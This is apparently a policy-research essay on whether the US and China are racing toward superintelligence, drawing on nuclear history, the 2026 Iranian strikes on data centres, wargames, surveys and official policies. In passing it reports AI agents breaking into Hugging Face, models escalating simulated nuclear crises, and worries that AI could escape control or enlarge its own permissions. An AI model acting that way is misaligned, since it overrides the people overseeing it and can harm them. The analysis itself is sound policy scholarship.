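Twice in the 1950s, America raced to close a gap with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had, or soon would have, hundreds of long-range bombers. America expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers. According to Belfield, the Soviets had only 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956, and design flaws kept these from reaching the American mainland.

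In 1957, the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred such missiles within about three years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". In 1961, a new American estimate put the Soviet total at four, while America had about forty.

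Several groups gained from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Air Force got more bombers and missiles, its contractors got the orders, and John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Air Force also tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. This doesn't show that anyone lied, but it is a good reason to ask who would benefit from a claim that China is racing to superintelligence.

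Khrushchev gained too, since his bluff made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was for a few years. But the bluff also gave America a reason to build the missiles that left the Soviet Union far behind. In October 1961, an American official publicly revealed that there was no missile gap. This humiliated Khrushchev, which Belfield thinks may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

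Correcting the estimate didn't stop the build-up. The Kennedy administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets built enough to overtake America in numbers by about 1970. Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the missile race forward by around five years. That figure is a guess about what would otherwise have happened, but the error probably made the race faster and more hostile. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival, as the CIA's 1949 forecast did, so a government can't protect itself by always assuming that its rival is behind.

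### Strikes on nuclear programmes

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq never used the reactor, so the attack succeeded in a narrow sense. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no dedicated weapons programme, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Syria didn't rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. A strike can stop a programme or make its owner more determined, and the attacker may not know beforehand which will happen.

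*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do either if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. All three are true of China from America's point of view. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programmes in countries that didn't yet have nuclear weapons, so their findings don't show that America would attack a country that could retaliate with them.

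Individual leaders matter as well. In 1963, the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about acting together against China's nuclear programme. A year later, Lyndon Johnson let China test its first bomb. Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that such differences come from the beliefs about nuclear proliferation that presidents held before taking office. If she is right, changes in AI capabilities may be a poor guide to whether a state will attack, because a new president could judge the same capabilities differently.

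Rivals can also agree not to attack each other's facilities. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement for nuclear facilities in 1988, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. This is a good precedent for the promise Mazarr wants America and China to make not to attack each other's AI projects. But unlike a nuclear facility, an AI model can be moved to another data centre.

### Iran's attacks on data centres

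Until 2026, strikes on data centres were hypothetical. On 28 February, America and Israel attacked Iran over its alleged nuclear weapons programme, and Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed damage to three sites. According to Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press in *Iran's revenge* (2026), drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain.

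*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war. An Iranian news agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work.

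Later events make it hard to believe that a near miss in Bahrain was an accident. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to hit, and attacked Amazon's Bahrain site again in July. America attacked an Iranian data centre in response to the earlier strikes. By August, the two countries had struck at least five data centres between them.

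Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon couldn't restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates after the Iranian strikes. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) found that some customers lost data permanently. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and Kahn quotes an analyst who says that destroying some of the cooling equipment can shut one down. A project that trained its most advanced model at a single site would have more to lose than Amazon, which designs its cloud so that other sites can take over if one fails.

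Iran was already at war, and it wanted to hurt the American military and the Gulf economies, not to slow anyone's AI research. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether a nuclear power would start a war over an AI project. But they show that a state will treat commercial computing as a military target, and that cheap drones can destroy it. Patell and Guest suggest keeping chips in a third country as a sign of good faith, but the attacks make this riskier because the host might not be able to protect them.

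### The Baruch Plan and the treaties that worked

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. America would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Neither side would go first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

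The plan asked the Soviet Union to stop while it was behind and to trust America to disarm later. It came too late, because Stalin had already ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet programme after the Potsdam Conference in the summer of 1945, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts. The physicist Niels Bohr had proposed bringing the Soviets in before the bomb existed, but Churchill blocked the idea. Ord points out that Bohr's proposal would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already getting the secrets.

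It's also unclear how much either side wanted a deal. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the period and found that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). According to Roussel and colleagues' model, America's clear lead could have helped, but only if Stalin had feared a disaster enough. He seems to have feared an American monopoly more than he feared one.

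The agreements that later worked were much less ambitious. In 1963, America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where tests were hardest to detect without inspections. In 1972, America and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. By then both sides had large arsenals, so neither had to accept permanent inferiority.

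Another treaty signed in 1972 banned biological weapons but had no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union broke it and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Belfield, this was at least partly because the Soviets assumed that America would cheat too. President Nixon had already ended the American programme, so even real restraint may not reassure a rival that can't verify it.

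The contrast between the two treaties is decent evidence that verification matters, although missile launchers were also much easier to count than laboratories. The timing is less encouraging, because the test ban came seventeen years and a nuclear crisis after the Baruch Plan, and an intelligence explosion could be over in a fraction of that time.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some researchers doubt that competition over AI is an arms race. The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more roughly comparable states, caused by their military rivalry and not by domestic pressures. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year, while in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, *Texas National Security Review*, 2021) applied this test and concluded that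 there was no AI arms race. The Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

By Wallace's definition, Scharre is probably still right, because most of the money comes from companies that mainly want to sell products. But military AI spending could hardly have met that definition. It was 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, so it would have had to grow about fifteenfold in one year to raise total spending by 10%. The main dangers in the models come from close rivals and hurried testing, which don't require large military budgets.

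Scharre accepts that the dangers are real but thinks "security dilemma" describes them better than "arms race". He also warns that talk of an arms race could itself encourage states to cut corners. In one of his examples, developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, were under schedule pressure and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A funding deadline was enough to make the developers skip tests, so removing foreign rivalry wouldn't remove every reason to rush.

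Governments made large errors about bombers and missiles during the Cold War, and they could easily make larger ones about AI. A satellite could show that the Soviets had four missiles, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing.

Governments also ran the nuclear programmes and could cancel them. Companies build most advanced AI, and they have customers and investors who want them to continue whatever a rival state does. Civilian and military uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology, and verification has worked before when the two were easy to tell apart. In late 2026, the companies closest to automating AI research sell closely related models to the public, which makes it hard to believe Katzke and Futerman's argument that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

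The largest difference is that an AI system might escape its owner's control, whereas a bomb has no aims of its own. The ignition scare is the only one of these cases in which a weapon that worked as intended might have destroyed the state that built it. Physicists could address that fear with equations they already had, but nobody can yet calculate whether a system more capable than its developers will stay under control. A government may therefore have to decide while its experts still disagree about the danger.

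## What exercises and surveys suggest about how people would decide

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival that is close to fully automating its AI research. Researchers have looked for clues in tabletop exercises, where players take roles such as president or head of an AI company, discuss a crisis of this kind and choose what to do. Unlike the states in a formal model, players can misread each other, disagree about the facts and think of options that nobody planned for. But the designers decide how fast AI improves, what goes wrong and when the game stops.

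### How the main exercises work

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules in 2019. Players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes the design after 30 events. The three lead facilitators later reviewed 43 games from September 2020 onwards, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

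The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems that improve their successors become superhuman by the end of 2027. The group drew on about 25 such exercises when it wrote the scenario. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing a rogue AI for an afternoon. Players can change how the story ends, but the speed of AI progress comes from the scenario, so the exercise can't test whether that forecast is right.

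RAND's exercises are shorter and much more numerous. RAND sets each one up as a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

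Everyone in RAND's exercises plays the American side, and China's moves are scripted. The exercises can therefore show how American advisers might reason about a Chinese AI programme, but not whether two governments would provoke each other into a race. Intelligence Rising is better suited to that question because people play both governments.

### What players thought winning would bring

Two Moonshots is the RAND scenario closest to an arms race. In it, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario.

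Players got the same news but drew very different conclusions from it, depending on what they already believed:

| What a player believed | What the player tended to recommend |
|---|---|
| The first state to reach AGI would gain a real advantage | A more aggressive response, carried out faster than normal government procedures allow |
| Falling behind China was a bigger threat than a danger to humanity | Countering China's progress or speeding up America's |
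| The safety risks were the bigger threat | Giving up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China |

This fits the formal models quite well, since a player who expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage has high enmity in their terms. Such players were also readier to consider measures that could destabilise a crisis between the two countries. The pattern also fits Whitlark's finding that American presidents' responses to foreign nuclear programmes depended on what they believed before taking office. If real meetings went the same way, who attended might matter as much as the intelligence report.

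The players reasonably wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Experts have argued about this for years without settling it, so a committee with a few days to decide would probably rely on its members' existing views.

Players often agreed on practical steps such as investing more capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data, all of which would speed up American AI. These steps are much easier to agree on than an attack or a treaty, because a committee can adopt them without deciding how dangerous AGI is. A government could therefore end up in a race without deciding that it was worth the risk. The Chinese government would probably see the same steps as evidence that America was trying to win.

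### What players didn't know about each other

In Intelligence Rising, players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

The pattern across the 43 games matches the models in which both states do better by holding back. But it gives those models less support than the number of games suggests, because the facilitators built the game to teach people about race dynamics, and its rules contain many of the same assumptions. If the rules make uncoordinated races dangerous, players who don't coordinate will usually do badly.

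The strongest experimental evidence on hidden information comes from a game about hacking nuclear forces. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, ran it with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer and reported it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The 580 players faced a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams learned that they had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. The researchers varied this between teams, which let them compare the effects of each piece of knowledge.

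Fear of being hacked did not give teams an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in a secret weapon was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to plan attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Teams that knew they were vulnerable were more inclined to let subordinates or machines launch weapons without waiting for orders.

Applied to AI, this suggests that a leading state that thinks its systems can disarm a rival may be more dangerous than a frightened state that has fallen behind. Burdette and Demelash took a different approach and reached a similar view, judging that a state defending a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack. The result also supports the worry that a state falling behind might automate its nuclear launch decisions. However, a hacking tool has a fairly clear use in a war, while a government might not know what its new AI system could do. That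 uncertainty could make the leading state more cautious than the teams with the hacking tool were.

A separate Hoover game concerns a crisis over Taiwan. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist describes playing one of China's top military leaders in autumn 2025. The Chinese team thought it was being cautious with an AI-enabled weapons system, but the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed soldiers, and the two countries came close to all-out war. The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how often such accidents would happen, but it does illustrate how a government could get drawn into a crisis by a system it had tried to use carefully. At a Hoover Institution panel in October 2025, specialists discussed how AI might stabilise or escalate a crisis between the two countries.

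### What deadlines changed

In Two Moonshots, players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by "AGI". Someone who took it to mean a system that could quickly outclass every rival thought there was very little time. Predd and colleagues also report that players had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's 12-month timetable were true. America had to make the same kind of judgment about Khrushchev's missile boasts.

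But all six runs used the same timetable. Without runs in which China's programme would take five years, nobody can tell how much of the urgency came from the deadline and how much came from learning that China was racing at all.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London varied the deadline, but with language models as the players. Three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, some open-ended and others with a final turn disclosed to the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in the open-ended games and lost all of them. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, often by escalating sharply near the end.

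A deadline might do this because it removes the chance to recover later. In an open-ended crisis, a losing player can hold back and wait for that chance, but on the last turn the player gains nothing by being patient and has no retaliation to fear. The laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gambles for much the same reason. An approaching intelligence explosion could look like a last turn to a state that did not expect to catch up once the explosion had begun.

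But Payne's result is about how one model behaved in a few games, and a head of government might not do the same. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues put teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, through a fictional crisis between America and China, and had language models simulate those teams. The people and the models made broadly similar choices but differed significantly on particular actions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson had AI players represent two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI players to escalate.

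Real deadlines are also vaguer than those in games. Neither state knows when the other will fully automate its research, or whether that would end the contest. This uncertainty could discourage gambling, since a government has less reason to gamble if it isn't sure this is its last chance to act. But a leader who expects that last chance at any moment may feel the pressure for months rather than only at the end.

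### Which government was worried

In one session of the AI 2027 exercise, the American government was more alarmed about AI and more competent than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In another session, China was the alarmed and competent government, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved as they normally would, and the AIs won easily.

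The likely explanation is that China has much less leverage over American AI development than the US has over China's. If the US wants to slow down, it can stop the leading projects itself and put pressure on others. China can stop only its own projects, so the leading American ones would continue.

Two games don't prove this, especially since the players in the second knew they were testing an unusual China. But the result fits the earlier calculation in which the less worried government determines whether there is a race. Unlike that calculation, it also suggests that it matters which government becomes more worried. An increase in worry in Washington would probably slow the race more than an equal increase in Beijing.

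### How much a game can prove

Most of these exercises have too few runs to show how often something would happen. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) draws on only four runs of its crisis. If an exercise had six sessions and none ended in an attack on a rival, the result would still be compatible with quite frequent attacks, because even a true attack rate of 39% would produce no attacks in six sessions about one time in twenty. With 43 sessions, the corresponding attack rate is 7%. Both calculations assume that the sessions are independent, which they aren't when the same people design and run all of them.

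Players also don't risk losing an election, a fortune or a country, so some may try a bold move just to see what happens. Others may be too careful, because colleagues are watching and may criticize them for starting a nuclear war. It's hard to know which effect is larger, and it may differ from one group to the next.

A two-hour session leaves out most of the other problems a government would face. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 RAND games about severe economic disruption caused by AI. Players had to plan for a period in which economic stability, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all collapse. A government in that position could slow AI down to calm its own population, or decide that it needed the wealth from faster AI. Either pressure could outweigh anything China did, and a game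 about a foreign rival would miss it.

Some recent exercises have at least used people closer to power. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had members of two congressional committees play the American government in a scenario that began in summer 2027. They weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026).

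These exercises are more informative about how governments work because real officials took part, but both dealt with cyberattacks and misuse rather than whether to race. In the CSIS exercise, an AI agent also played the Chinese side. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's designers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That may be a reasonable way to imitate China's hackers, but it is a poor way to predict what China's leaders would do about superintelligence, since no past operation resembles that decision.

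A more basic objection is that people start treating invented crises as evidence that such crises are coming. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) makes this objection about AI companies reportedly rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack, which they expect within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that the same thing has happened in American cybersecurity policy for thirty years, with serious people imagining a disaster and the press then reporting their concern as a reason to worry.

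The complaint is fair when someone cites a game as evidence that a disaster is likely. It applies less to RAND, since Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". But practice can change officials' beliefs as well as their skills. After several afternoons responding to a simulated Chinese dash for AGI, they may be quicker to see one in an ambiguous intelligence report, and Girven doesn't address that risk.

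### What AI researchers expect

In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The middle estimate gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation fully, respondents gave a middle estimate of 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap is a reason to be wary of relying on either date.

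These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. But the survey also asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. So even before automated research had taken off, researchers did not agree that slowing down would be good, and governments will be able to find experts who support whichever choice they prefer.

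In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from frontier laboratories and universities about automating AI research. Twenty of them called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI systems to develop from assistants into autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were generally more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the laboratories.

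That difference has two obvious explanations. The first is that laboratory staff can see unreleased systems, and the gap between public and private information at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much this can matter. The second is that people who believe in explosive growth are more likely to join a company that is trying to cause it, and their shares are worth more if they are right. The speed-up since the interviews makes the first explanation more plausible than it was in 2025, but it doesn't show that growth will become explosive.

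Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best systems for coding and research to themselves. If they are right, rival states will know less about each other when the stakes are highest. Nearly all favoured more transparency, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that AI development must not cross. Transparency has wider support partly because it commits nobody to stopping, so this agreement might not last if a system were found to be dangerous.

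Neither the survey nor the interviews show how researchers would behave. Someone who thinks that automating AI research is among the gravest dangers in the world may still help automate it. A researcher at a laboratory faces a small version of the states' problem, because quitting or slowing down changes little if everyone else carries on.

### What the public wants

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly or more carefully, though the size of the majority depends on the question:

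| Poll of Americans | Result |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | 64% said AI was developing too fast |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% said superintelligence should wait until it was demonstrably safe and controllable |
| YouGov, 2023 | 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction |

The two 64% figures match by coincidence, since someone can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or schools without having a view on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite the second and third polls as signs of rising concern, and also report that about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause in 2023. But the questions differed and the polls were taken in different years, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

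None of these questions mentions a rival, but a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute did. About three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. This is evidence that voters don't automatically support a race when they are told about one. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it sound tough as well as prudent. The careful approach would probably have drawn less support if the question had said it would let China get ahead.

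People who would hold back whatever China did and people who would hold back only if China did too would both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. The difference between them is important for predicting a race because, in a trust dilemma, the second group supports an agreement but opposes a unilateral pause. A more useful poll would ask each person whether to hold back if China slows down and whether to hold back if it doesn't.

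In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This doesn't show that Chinese respondents want to race, because people who like current AI products might still fear superintelligence. In 2023, the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing asked 566 people in China about the proposed six-month pause. Only about 27% supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but around 90% wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model used in public services. The sample was small and self-selected, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise an industry that their government promotes.

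Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, so public opinion about AI puts less direct pressure on them than it does on an American president. Even in America the pressure may be slight, since a voter can think AI is developing too fast and still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration.

The views of officials would be more informative, but the available surveys mostly cover officials who wouldn't decide whether to sabotage a rival's data centre. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. The few dozen people in Washington and Beijing who might decide on sabotage are hard to survey. They also have good reason not to answer honestly, because revealing how much evidence they would need to justify an attack would show the rival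 how far it could safely go.

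## What governments and laboratories have done so far

American politicians and executives often say that the country is in an AI race with China. These statements are weak evidence of a race, because politicians can use them to win funding and companies can use them to avoid regulation. Government actions are better evidence, especially when they involve a sacrifice. A state that spends heavily on AI may simply want a richer economy, but one that gives up trade, money or safety to stay ahead of a particular rival is probably racing.

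### What America has said and done

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Two years later, private companies still own and pay for the leading American projects, and the government mostly tries to make their work easier.

The Trump administration set out its plan for winning the AI race in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan describes a race for global dominance in AI, but it mainly defines winning as having the largest AI industry, which would let America set technical standards and gain wealth and military strength. It proposes less regulation, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, though Rendall and colleagues think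 the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its developers intended.

Trump's statements on AI changed a good deal in autumn 2026. On 14 September, the Associated Press quoted him calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The next day he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

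The condition about China is probably the most informative of these remarks. Someone who would accept limits as long as a rival didn't pull far ahead has roughly the preferences of a player in a trust dilemma. But a Chinese official who read all the statements would have trouble guessing what Trump would do in a crisis. The company commitments are also voluntary, and hiring an auditor is much cheaper than delaying a model.

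Chip controls are the clearest case of America sacrificing its own companies' sales to hold China back. The government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with the earlier rules. The administration then began to loosen the controls. It reversed the H20 decision in July and later negotiated a 15% share of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

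These sales are hard to explain if the administration believes it is in a race to automate AI research. In the model behind the estimates of *r*, doubling a laggard's chips doubles its AI workforce and multiplies its rate of progress by $2^{\lambda}$, which is 2.6 at the estimated $\lambda$ of 1.40 and 1.4 if $\lambda$ is only 0.5. Rendall and colleagues reasonably take the loosening as a sign that America hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. A government in a hurry to win would also have tried to keep its AI staff, but they note that job cuts in early 2025 targeted all probationary federal employees, a group that included most of that staff.

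### China's official policy

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean AI with many uses, which was a safe reading when Beijing used it in 2017. But Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. Even so, AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's 2026 AI agenda prioritises concrete deployment targets. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but hasn't made it the centre of its strategy.

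Communist Party publications give a similar impression. In June 2026 a Party journal published Yang Jianlei's essay on China's strengths and weaknesses in AI as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"). The strengths include a plentiful and stable supply of electricity, the world's most complete industrial base and millions of manufacturing companies in which to try things out. The weaknesses include dependence on foreign chips for training and a habit of improving on other people's ideas. Yang treats AI as a tool of production and wants China to find a path that depends less on piling up computing power. This is a plan for competing under sanctions, and a country preparing for a sprint to superintelligence would be unlikely to choose it.

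When leading American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese government dismissed the idea in a three-sentence statement (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). The statement fits the view that Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence, since a government that doesn't expect such a system has little reason to hurry towards one, though it would also see little reason to slow down.

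Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a much more worried article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). The writer, who signs as Qing Yuan, says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* repeated the warning on its website on 27 November, so it wasn't an editorial slip.

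But the warning is one sentence in a long article, and some Chinese readers think the phrase for "intelligence explosion" means a looser "burst" of intelligence. Most of the article concerns rules that don't fit together, the gap between rich and poor countries, and unnamed countries that impose export controls. Qing Yuan wants red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also wants industry to have room to experiment and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The article probably means that Chinese officials can now discuss the danger openly, but it doesn't show that they would give anything up to avoid it.

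Another article on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), suggests that they see America as the main source of danger. Published in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it cited the incident as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety. Many Americans have the same worry about China. If each government believes the other is more careless, each has an extra reason to win the race, which Tan calls a saviour premium.

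Some Chinese experts specifically want limits on automated research. At a conference in November, Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed four rules, which Guangming Online reported in *如何给智能体划边界？* ("How should we draw boundaries for AI agents?"). Under these rules, AI systems could make plans but not rewrite their ultimate goals, improve themselves but not approve their own evolution, use resources but not expand by themselves, and use tools but not enlarge their own permissions. The second rule would allow almost the whole feedback loop to run, as long as a person approved each new system. If systems improved very quickly, that approval could easily become a formality.

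China has also begun to restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

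Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race is under way, partly because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The Chinese draft weakens this argument a little, but it would also make it easier for the country's laboratories to publish their models, which any American company could then study. A state guarding a path to superintelligence would be unlikely to allow that. The draft looks more like a way to gain leverage over trade and keep control of companies that move abroad.

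### Self-improving systems in Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories are more openly interested in automated AI research than their government is. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies have written a report, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes as a plan for AI that improves without human intervention.

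Qian also found laboratories doing this kind of work without using the usual terms for it. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published work on a system that trains on records of its own tool use. The institute says it discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. Anthropic reported a similar share for May, and it is just as hard to estimate from MiniMax's figure how much faster research has become.

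Automating its programming saves a company money whatever it believes about superintelligence. So the feedback loop could begin in China without a government decision, and an American analyst who searched official speeches for the word "AGI" would miss it.

Chinese laboratories expect the loop to work differently. Many Chinese scientists think that human-level intelligence requires experience of the physical world, and therefore robots as well as code. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, holds a version of this view. A loop that depended on robots would be much slower than one that needed only software. Qian suggests that the theory appeals partly because China has many factories and few advanced chips, and that American laboratories may favour software for the opposite reason.

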